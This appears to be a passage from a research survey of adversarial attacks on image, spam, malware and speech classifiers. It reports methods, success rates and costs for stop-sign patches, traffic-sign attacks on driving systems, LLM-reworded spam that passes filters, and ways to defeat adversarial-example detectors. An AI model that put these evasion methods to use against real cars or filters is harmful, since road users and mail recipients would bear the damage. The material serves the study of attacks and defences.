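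An attacker can easily fill a memory of 50 queries, however. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attack succeeded almost every time once the attacker sent enough unrelated pictures between the attack's own queries. Against the adversarially trained classifier, the attack needed about 15 rounds, so 50 unrelated pictures per round would add about 770 queries, or roughly a dollar. But they argue that the attacker has to guess the memory's length, and that guessing too low raises the alarm. The added cost also grows in proportion to the memory's length. Blacklight's developers proposed clearing its memory only once a day, and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack.

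An attacker's risk of being noticed depends on whether anyone is monitoring the system. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented cases of evasion, some by criminals and some by security researchers. Three of the systems answered queries by design, and the case reports do not discuss monitoring or logging as a countermeasure.

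## Attacks on physical objects seen through a camera

An attacker who uploads a file can set every pixel the model receives, but one who alters a road sign controls only what is on the sign. The pixels also depend on the camera's distance and angle, the light, the lens, and the printer, which never reproduces colours exactly.

Distance is especially hard on fine patterns. An object of width L at distance D appears in the picture with a width of

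s = f × L / D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. Take an f of 1,000 and a stop sign 0.76 metres (30 inches) wide. The sign is 76 pixels wide at 10 metres and 19 pixels wide at 40 metres, so each pixel in the distant view averages a block of 16 from the near one. If the perturbation raises some of those 16 values and lowers others more or less at random, most of it cancels out and only about a quarter of its strength is left.

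### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested how much of a perturbation survives printing and photographing. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception-v3. They worked in normal indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and did not adapt the perturbations for printing. The table gives the share of pictures the network classified correctly at ε = 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen photographs in each row.

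| Attack | Passes per image | Altered file | Altered, printed and photographed | Unaltered, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 2 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| 20 small steps | 40 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| 20 small steps toward the least likely class | 40 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The one-step attack, which needs the least computation, survived printing and photographing best. The third attack, which takes repeated steps, fooled the network on almost every image file, but once the images were printed and photographed, it lowered accuracy by only 11 percentage points. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which the camera is more likely to erase. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter does much better. When they kept only pictures on which the one-step attack had already produced a confident mistake, the network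 classified just 5.1% of the photographed prints correctly.

In the same year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. Their search took more computation than the one-step attack, and they tuned it so that the pattern would still work after printing. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount.

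### The stop-sign experiment of July 2017

Both experiments used pictures taken from a short distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. They photographed real stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The small prints stood in for a full-size sign a few metres away. To favour the attacks, they used an ε of 51/255, more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had used on prints.

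The main target was YOLO, an object detector. A detector has to find each object in a scene, draw a box around it and label it, while a classifier only has to label a picture. The table shows how often YOLO found the printed stop signs.

| Version of the sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| 20 steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

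At 1.5 metres the perturbations made no noticeable difference. This is limited evidence that the attacks fail at that distance, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints there, which left few detections to prevent. Lu and colleagues also tested a one-step pattern computed against a separate sign classifier, and it did lower the detection rate, from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They explain that this pattern was coarser, so it remained visible from further away. A pattern may therefore work best at one particular distance, which could be one where missing the sign is dangerous.

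Lu and colleagues also fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times, with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO processing two frames a second. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. They argued that a pattern fools the detector only within a narrow range of distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

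They wrote that adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build one that works under many or most viewing conditions. Their experiment couldn't settle whether anyone could, because all three attacks had optimised the perturbation for one exact view. In effect, it showed that attacks designed for digital image files work poorly on the road.

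### Optimising for many views at once

A reply came the same month from Anish Athalye and colleagues, who put the changing view into the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation, picks random transformations t, such as zooming, rotating or brightening the image, and looks for an altered image x′ that works on average across them. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, give the problem as

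minimise the average over t of L(f(t(x′)), y′), subject to the average over t of d(t(x′), t(x)) < ε

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the wrong class the attacker wants, L is the loss for that class, and d is the distance between the two images after both undergo the same transformation. The attacker estimates the averages from a batch of random transformations. A detail that helps at only one scale contributes little to the average gradient, so the search tends to produce coarser changes that help in most views.

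Athalye and colleagues first made a picture of a cat that a classifier got wrong at many scales, with the fur only slightly blurred. A second picture worked at many orientations as well as scales, but had obviously been tampered with. They then made physical objects that classifiers got wrong from many angles. Morgulis and colleagues write that the objects also worked over a range of distances, while members of the stop-sign group describe the distance as roughly fixed. If it was fixed, the objects met the July condition for angle but not for distance.

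An attacker can keep a pattern working as the view changes for a few cents of extra computation, although the pattern usually has to become more visible as well. Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics supplier Harman, drew 32 new transformations at every step. Over 3,000 steps, that makes 96,000 views and 192,000 passes through the model, 960 times as many passes as a 100-step PGD attack. By their account, optimisation attacks of this kind take one to four minutes per image, which would cost 3 to 13 cents at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

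### Printed signs, stickers and patches

Also in 2017, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made stop signs that a sign classifier misread, including a version with small stickers. But they cropped each video frame to the sign before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Jiajun Lu's group ran a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, on pictures of those signs, and it found them reliably.

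In December the group reported success with an attack of its own. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the eight corners of the sign by hand in every frame, 880 points in all, so that a program could paste any pattern onto the sign at the correct size and angle. Using the frames from 12 of the videos, the program then looked for the pattern T that minimises

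(1/N) · Σ (highest stop-sign score of any box in frame i, with T pasted in)

where N is the number of frames. It changed each pixel value by the smallest possible amount per step, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The researchers made three patterns, printed them and stuck them on a real 30-inch sign. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN still found that sign and how often it found an ordinary sign nearby.

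| Pattern | Pasted into video | Printed and filmed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change, first version | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Large change, second version | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme change | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked in edited video, but only the extreme one clearly worked when printed. The comparison with an ordinary sign probably understates its effect, because the ordinary sign was smaller and so harder to detect. Faster R-CNN detected the extreme sign in 17% of frames against trees, 49% of frames against the sky, and 48 of 51 close-up frames against the sky. YOLO, which was not used in the search for the patterns, detected it in 50% of all frames.

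The December result showed that the July dismissal was too broad, but it also supported part of it. The change to the sign was much more visible than the faint noise used in attacks on image files. Lu and colleagues suspected that detectors have a natural defence because they must find the bounding box themselves, and their attempts to confine the pattern to a small area of the sign mostly failed.

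Other researchers dropped the requirement that changes be small. In December 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which can change pixels by any amount but only within a limited region, so an ε for the whole image no longer describes the attack. Stickers suit this approach. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported that a pattern on a stop sign hid it from the detector YOLO v2 in about 63.5% of frames within 30 feet. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test in the original setting and reported a rate of 61.0%.

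### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car braking at a steady rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops. Under hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that distance is 10.4 metres from 25 miles per hour, 15.0 metres from 30 and 20.4 metres from 35. At these speeds, an attack that works only within the last 30 feet (9.1 metres) therefore takes effect after the car should have started braking.

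Wang and colleagues tested how the attacks affected the car itself. Earlier researchers had filmed while moving straight toward the sign. Wang's team instead filmed from the lane, with the sign at the roadside where a driver would see it. They printed full-size signs, recorded them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found them. The detection rates for the 2018 attack on YOLO v2 were as follows.

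| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The attack's success rate averages 71.2% over nine distance bands, but five of those bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 never detected the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

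The researchers then fed the measured rates into a driving simulator. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of real frames at a given distance, the simulator dropped 60% of the detections there at random. The simulated car also had a tracker, a planner and speed control. A tracker links detections across frames, so that the car doesn't lose an object after a single missed detection. With the settings of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the tracker starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in half the frames, the chance that any given six frames all miss it is 1.6%. The chance rises to 89% if the attack hides the sign in 98% of frames.

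Wang and colleagues tested five attack-detector pairs at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs at each speed. The car never drove past the stop line, even though the attacks' average success rates against the detectors ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. In every case, the car had begun tracking the sign before it had to brake.

They then redesigned two of the attacks, starting with the sizes at which the search practises. Earlier work had sampled sign sizes evenly, but a car at constant speed sees small signs much more often than large ones. With the camera from the beginning of this section, the sign grows from 19 to 25 pixels while the car drives from 40 metres to 30, and from 38 to 76 while it drives the same distance from 20 metres to 10. Working this out for every size gives

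p(s) ∝ 1/s²

so the search should see a sign of 20 pixels four times as often as one of 40. The second change was to practise only at distances that affect the decision, between the point where the detector can first see the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time. The table gives the share of runs in which the car drove past the stop line, before and after the redesign.

| Attack target | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
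|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The six results for the redesigned attacks average 72%, compared with about 20% using only the new sizes and about 28% using only the new distances. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to decide from further away, where the sign is small and easier to hide. The 10% for YOLO v5 required an additional change that made the pattern smoother.

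The original attacks' zero violation rates depended partly on hard braking. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 miles per hour needs 36 metres to stop, and the original attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres. With this gentler braking, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Some of this effect came from the detector's own errors, since it missed even the unaltered sign in about half the frames at that distance.

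The zeros don't hold for pedestrians either. In 2020, Kaidi Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt pattern to hide its wearer from detectors. In the simulator, the original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. For this test, the researchers digitally added the pattern to the shirt in real videos, so the results don't account for printing errors or the folds of real cloth.

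All of these attacks were white-box, and the car was simulated. Dropping detections at random also treats each frame as independent. On a road, consecutive frames look similar, so misses probably come in runs. Those runs could last long enough for the tracker to lose the sign, or they could leave long stretches of uninterrupted detections that help the tracker.

### Tests on production cars

Morgulis and colleagues tested their attack on a real car in 2019. They had no access to its sign-recognition model and could see only its final answer, so they trained substitute models on 11,400 pictures of German speed-limit signs. While computing each perturbation, they randomly varied the sign's size, perspective and brightness so that the perturbation would still work under real viewing conditions. They also restricted it to shades of grey, so that people might take it for wear or sun damage. They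 first guessed that fewer than 5% of the patterns would also fool the car's model. They report that the finished signs fooled the car's system consistently in drive-by tests.

That result has not proved typical. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial sign-recognition systems against attacks from earlier research. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of these systems, but that success did not generalise. One reason, according to the study, is that once a car has recognised a sign, it can keep the sign in memory even if the camera stops recognising it.

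Memory of this kind affects different attacks in opposite ways. Suppose a car processes 40 frames on its way to a sign, treats each frame independently and remembers anything it recognises once. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames then succeeds with a probability of

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

An attack that makes the car see a false sign in only 5% of frames has the opposite odds, because a single mistake is enough:

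1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Real systems may require several frames to agree, which would lower the second figure. The difference could still help explain the 2019 success, because changing one speed limit into another creates a false reading, while most stop-sign attacks are meant to keep the sign from being detected. The cars and attacks also differed, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) nonetheless calls adversarial examples a "huge threat" to driving tasks, including sign recognition. That description is fair for detectors tested on their own. Existing attacks generalise poorly to commercial systems, which suggests that they pose a smaller threat there, although the simulator results show how much a redesign can improve an attack.

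### What the materials cost

The materials are cheap. Wang and colleagues printed their stop signs on 11-by-17-inch ledger paper and joined the sheets. A 30-inch sign takes six sheets, which cost $3 at an assumed 50 cents per colour sheet. Paper wouldn't last long in the rain, so a more durable sign would cost more.

Finding a pattern that works on someone else's car costs more than making one. If 5% of patterns transfer, as Morgulis and colleagues first feared, an attacker has to try 20 on average to find one that works. Computing 20 patterns would cost between $0.67 and $2.67, and printing them would cost $60. The attacker also needs a car of the right model to test them on, a quiet place to drive it, and time for repeated approaches. Cheaper computation does little to reduce the expense and time of printing and testing.

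Unlike an altered file, a finished sign works on every passing car that has the vulnerable system, with no further effort or expense per car. But someone has to put it up at the roadside in view of other people, and the police can later examine it. An attacker willing to do that could simply vandalise an existing sign instead.

The table sets out what each study used and found.

| Study | Materials | Preparation | Knowledge needed | Result |
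|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Office printer, phone | One gradient step, with no allowance for the camera | White-box | 36% of prints classified correctly, against 80% unaltered |
| Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | Printed spectacle frames | Optimisation tuned for printing | White-box and black-box versions | Wrong identity in close-up photographs |
| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 | A4 and poster prints | Three standard attacks, each for a single view | White-box | Rare errors in drive-by tests |
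| Lu and colleagues, December 2017 | Poster print on a real sign | Hand-marked video, up to thousands of steps | White-box for Faster R-CNN | Strongest pattern detected in 37% of frames, against 74% for an ordinary sign |
| Morgulis and colleagues, 2019 | Printed speed-limit signs | Random transformations, 1–4 minutes per image | Substitute models and the car's final answer | Consistent success reported on a production car |
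| Wang and colleagues, 2023, original attacks | Joined ledger sheets | Sign sizes chosen without regard to braking | White-box | No stop-sign violations in the main simulated test |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023, redesigned attacks | Joined ledger sheets | Sizes and distances matched to the car | White-box, plus braking and camera data | Violations in 72% of simulated runs on average |
| *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | Physical signs | Attacks from earlier research | No access to the cars' models | Reliable success against certain functions, but poor generalisation overall |

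## Classifiers of spam, malware and speech

An attacker can slightly change every pixel in a photograph without changing what it shows. A word in an email is either present or absent, and one changed byte can stop a program from running. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording, much as to an image, but a speech recogniser returns a whole sentence instead of a single label.

### Spam

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, wrote down a formula for the attacker's cost eight years before research on image perturbations took off. Let x⁰ be the message a spammer would most like to send, the one with the best sales pitch, and let x be an altered version. The cost of the alteration is

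a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ|

Each xᵢ records one feature of the message, such as whether a certain word appears, and aᵢ is how much the spammer loses by changing it. Removing the product's name, for example, hurts the pitch more than removing most other words. The spammer wants to get a message past the filter with the smallest total loss. Lowd and Meek asked whether someone who has one spam message and one legitimate message, and can learn about the filter only by sending test messages, could get close to that minimum with a limited number of tests. That number could grow polynomially with the number of features, but not exponentially.

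They answered this for linear classifiers that block a message when its score is too high. If the features can take any value, the attacker needs to change only the one with the largest weight relative to its cost. The problem is harder when features record only whether a word is present or absent, and even working out whether a given word matters can be computationally intractable. But if every change has the same cost, the attacker can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from a legitimate message and treats every word that differs from the spam as a change. It undoes each unnecessary change, then looks for single changes that can replace two others. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its strongest change would outweigh the two weakest current ones combined, so the search would find a replacement and continue.

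Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, while a maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together.

| Filter | Words the attacker could try | Median words changed | Median queries |
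|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

With the shorter word list, the attacker needed at most a tenth as many queries and had to change only a few more words. The medians exclude runs in which the search never got started, which made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

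These queries disguise only a single message. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper by the same researchers, describes how to find lists of words that a spammer could add to any message. To get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, a spammer needed 149 added words with no queries, 20 words with 4,262 queries, or 9 words with 68,987 queries. The last 64,725 queries save 11 words per message. That is one extra query for every 154 messages if the spammer sends ten million, but 65 per message if the spammer can reach only 1,000 mailboxes.

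The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes without an attack, but an attacker who could send test messages needed far fewer words to fool it than to fool naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter relied more heavily on a few features with very large weights. A filter's accuracy without an attack is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to evade.

Retraining a filter forces the spammer to build a new word list, so N in the cost formula from the beginning is only the number of messages sent before the next retraining. Before retraining, the best word lists reduced the amount of blocked spam by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on messages containing the added words, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The test reused the same word lists, so it doesn't show how well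 a retrained filter would resist a spammer who searched for new ones.

#### Fewer queries and automatic rewriting

*Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes a score-based attack designed to minimise the number of queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for cases where measurements must be kept few. After every query, the attack updates a statistical estimate of how the score depends on the features, then tries a point where the estimate is promising or very uncertain. When the total change allowed was small, the attack needed about a tenth as many queries as a random search. In one case, against a neural network, it needed 16 queries on average, while the random search needed more than 400. The random search stopped at 500 queries, so the true gap may be wider.

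However, the attack changed only the 55 numbers that described each email, so a spammer would still have to write a message that matched the changed numbers.

Language models have made it cheap to reword spam. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. Rewording cost 0.17 cents per email, and 73.7% of the reworded messages got through, compared with none when the researchers only swapped suspicious words for milder ones.

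The 73.7% applies to messages from which the researchers had removed most of the headers, the technical information that accompanies an email. Without those headers, SpamAssassin caught only 189 of 2,091 spam messages even before any rewording. With the original headers in place, 9.4% of the reworded messages got through. At that rate, each successful message cost about 1.8 cents, which is very little for a text that goes to thousands of people. But the spam was nearly 20 years old and the filter had its default settings, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a large mail provider's filters.

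The cost also depended on the language model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reported that GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, worked well as spam filters after further training but remained vulnerable to altered messages. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) automated attacks on text classifiers by using language models to plan the changes. The altered texts also fooled models that were not used to create them, so an attacker may be able to prepare text on a substitute model, as with images.

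### Malware

A malicious program must still work after the attacker alters it, and keeping the numerical size of the change (ε) small is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. On ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and the byte 117 "jump if not equal". A change of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 would be invisible in a photograph, but here it reverses a decision in the program. Adding a million bytes that the program never uses, however, does not change its behaviour.

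This makes gradients much less useful. An attacker can use a gradient to see which numbers in the classifier's description of a file should rise or fall, but then has to find a working program that fits the new description. Similarly, contestants in the phishing competition had to keep their altered pages looking the same in a browser.

Checking that the altered program still works can take longer than the search. If an attacker runs 1,000 altered versions for a minute each on an isolated test machine, the tests take about 17 hours, whereas 1,000 passes through an image classifier take half a second at the speed assumed earlier. The attacker can avoid most of the testing by making only changes that cannot affect the program's behaviour. That leaves fewer changes to choose from, and a defender may recognise them more easily.

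In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the optimisation is cheap and the main expense is building a tool that produces a varied set of attacks "with no obvious watermarks". If all the altered files share a recognisable trace, a defender who finds it in one can block the rest. The attacker then loses the whole investment in the tool, much as a spammer's word list stops working when the filter is retrained.

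An attacker who fools the classifier may still be detected by other means. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that network intrusion detectors typically handle inputs that match a known signature separately, without machine learning. They also describe a contest in which participants used expert knowledge to easily fool malware detectors whose developers had prepared for such attacks. But there is much less research on these classifiers than on image classifiers. Of the 88 papers they reviewed, 63% used images in their tests and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion.

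### Speech

Early attacks on speech transcription took far more computation than attacks on images. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made white-box attacks on DeepSpeech, an open speech-recognition network. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript exactly matched their chosen phrase, because an untargeted attack could succeed by causing a single spelling mistake, which achieves little.

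DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives every frame a probability for each letter, the space and a blank. To read off the text, the system merges repeated letters and drops the blanks, so that "c–aat" becomes "cat". A one-second recording offers about 23 million ways to spell "cat", and the probability of a phrase p is the sum over all of them:

Pr(p) = Σ over π of [ y₁(π₁) × y₂(π₂) × … × yₙ(πₙ) ]

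Here π is one sequence of letters and blanks that reduces to p, n is the number of frames, and yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of symbol πᵢ at frame i. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing the sequences. The attack takes up to 5,000 gradient steps to raise this sum, and lowers the limit on the noise whenever it succeeds.

Carlini and Wagner tried to get each of 100 recordings transcribed as ten different wrong phrases, and every attempt succeeded. The peak of the added noise was on average 31 decibels below the recording's, or about a thirty-fifth as high. One example took about an hour on a single GPU, or $2 at the price assumed earlier. Generating ten at once cut the time to a few minutes each, or roughly 20 cents. The fast gradient sign method could cause errors in the transcript but couldn't produce a chosen phrase, so it couldn't make these attacks as cheap as it had made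 attacks on images.

#### Playing the sound through the air

None of those recordings worked when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone picked them up. The attack could survive milder disturbances, but only with a louder perturbation that was easier to hear. The perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder, or three times the amplitude, to survive a little random noise, and about 15 decibels louder, or nearly six times the amplitude, to survive MP3 compression.

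In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues hid the noise where louder sounds in the recording mask it, and confirmed with human listeners that it was effectively imperceptible. They also made perturbations that survived echoes and other distortions, but only in simulated rooms. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes two attempts in real rooms. One included simulated echoes in the search and succeeded about 60% of the time. The other also removed features specific to one device or room, and reached 90% at distances of up to 6 metres. The attacker has to optimise for many conditions at once, as with road signs.

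The number of queries needed was also a serious obstacle. The same 2021 paper reports that an early kind of black-box attack had a low success rate even after 300,000 queries, which is 417 hours of audio if each clip lasts five seconds. A program can send clips to an online service in parallel, but someone attacking a voice assistant in a room has to play them aloud, one after another. Attackers also get little feedback, because most commercial services return only the transcript, without confidence scores, according to *ALIF* (2024).

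By 2024 some attackers needed no queries. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) prepares the sound on several substitute models in turn. It reports 100% success against four online services, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.91 decibels. It also reports 100% success against commercial voice-controlled devices when the sound is played through the air, but with a ratio of 15.77 decibels. The noise was therefore about twice as strong in amplitude relative to the recording, which roughly indicates how much more noise an attack through the air needs. The perturbation also starts as a quiet copy of the spoken command, so an attentive listener may be more likely to notice it than plain noise.

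#### Which substitute works

Results from 2026 show that the choice of substitute can decide whether a speech attack works at all. Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, writes its transcript one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. DeepSpeech is instead a CTC model, a type that scores every frame. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) prepared attacks on two CTC models with four black-box methods, and none of them transferred to a small version of Whisper. Neither giving the attack the correct transcript nor changing the substitute helped.

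*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that transfer can work in the other direction. Audio prepared on the small version of Whisper caused transcription errors in smaller and larger versions and in two CTC models. The attack changed features of the speech and generated new audio from them, whereas most attacks add noise to the original recording. Either the choice of source model or the method could explain the better transfer. The result isn't comparable to the 100% reported in 2024, because causing errors is much easier than producing a chosen command.

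An attacker is best placed when a company has built its recogniser from a public one. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made on a public model work almost as well against privately fine-tuned versions as white-box attacks would. Such fine-tuning is common, and the attacker can download the public model for free. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that suppresses this transfer.

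Hiding speech from a transcription model is easier. Carlini and Wagner could make a model transcribe any phrase as silence by adding noise more than 45 decibels quieter than the recording. Most later attacks still had to compute new noise for each recording, but *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) cites a 2024 attack by Raina and colleagues in which one short sound, computed once, makes Whisper end its transcript early.

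### How the costs compare with those for images

| Input | What the attacker must preserve | Feedback | Main cost | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | What a person sees | Scores or labels, or none with a substitute | Flagged queries online, materials and testing on the road | Far fewer queries, and often none |
| Spam | The sales pitch and any links | Whether a test message gets through | Finding wording that works, again after each retraining | Rewriting costs a fraction of a cent, but success depends heavily on the filter |
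| Malware | What the program does | Whether the product blocks the file | Engineering varied files that still work | Cheaper optimisation helps little |
| Speech | What a listener hears | Usually only the transcript or the device's reaction | A suitable substitute, and louder noise through the air | From 300,000 queries to none in some attacks |

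## Human labour, ready-made tools and automation

Skill and working time are harder to measure than queries because they are rarely recorded. The 2021 phishing contest mentioned near the beginning is one of the few cases with some evidence of both. Security practitioners gave each entrant ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors. Entrants had to change each page's HTML so that the page looked the same in a browser but every detector put its probability of being phishing below 0.1. They could see the detectors' scores but not their internals. Entrants earned one point for each detector that a page evaded, up to a maximum of 70, and query counts broke ties.

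Four teams had perfect scores. The fees in the table use 2023 prices for image services because the contest charged nothing per query.

| Place | People | Queries | First and last submission | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Two | 320 | Days 31 and 42 | $0.32–0.48 |
| 2nd | Unknown | 343 | Days 31 and 41 | $0.34–0.51 |
| 3rd | One | 608 | Days 5 and 12 | $0.61–0.91 |
| 4th | Unknown | 9,982 | Days 17 and 42 | $10–15 |

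The two winners spent 42 days each, or 84 person-days in total, while the third-placed entrant spent 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, but by their own figures it is sevenfold. The winners used 288 fewer queries than that entrant, which saved them 29 to 43 cents.

These figures count calendar days, not logged days of work. The winners first submitted on day 31, and there is no record of what they did before then. If they started that day, they spent 24 person-days, twice as many as the third-placed entrant.

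The rules also influenced how people worked. From day 12, every competitor could see on the public leaderboard that the lowest count so far was 608 queries. The winners later wrote that they had first considered copying the detectors with a substitute model, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea because the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the score of 343 appeared on the leaderboard ten days after the winners' first submission. They still think the winners might have chosen the substitute model if the scores had been secret.

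The winners' knowledge of HTML let them skip most of the search, so they used fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector. The fourth-placed team, which probably automated its attack, used about 143. But at the $50 an hour assumed for the handbag seller, that team's total query fees would buy only 12 to 18 minutes of work. An attacker who pays for both labour and queries might well prefer the fourth-placed team's attack, unless flagged queries carry a penalty.

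Expertise mattered even more in the previous year's malware contest, mentioned in the last section. Defenders submitted detectors, and attackers then altered 50 malicious programs. The winning detector included a layer meant to catch people probing it, and stopped 77% of the programs that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 past every detector by using a well-known trick, placing the malicious program inside another file.

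### Why a new defence took an expert to break

Deciding what to optimise is often the hardest part of attacking a defended model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. One, by Gong and colleagues, adds a second network that labels each picture as natural or adversarial. On MNIST digits, this network detected 98% of the examples made by an attacker who didn't know about it.

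An attacker who does know has to fool both networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single artificial classifier, G, with an extra class for "adversarial" after the N ordinary ones:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1 to N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) × (the largest of the scores Z_F(x)ᵢ), where n = N

Z_F gives the original classifier's raw scores, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies the picture as adversarial. When Z_D is positive, the extra class gets the top score, so any picture that G puts in an ordinary class has fooled both networks. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack on G succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

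The formula for the loss is short, but Carlini and Wagner describe designing it as the most difficult step. They found that the obvious choice often made a defence look much stronger than it was. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of the constant c balances it against the size of the perturbation, so they kept G mostly linear. With a suitable loss for each defence, they evaded all ten detectors. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

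Breaking defences that hide the gradient takes a different kind of ingenuity. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for attackers.

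Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. But the rounded picture g(x) is always close to x, so over larger changes the rounded value rises about as fast as the original. The attacker can therefore keep the rounding in the forward pass and ignore it in the backward pass:

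∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

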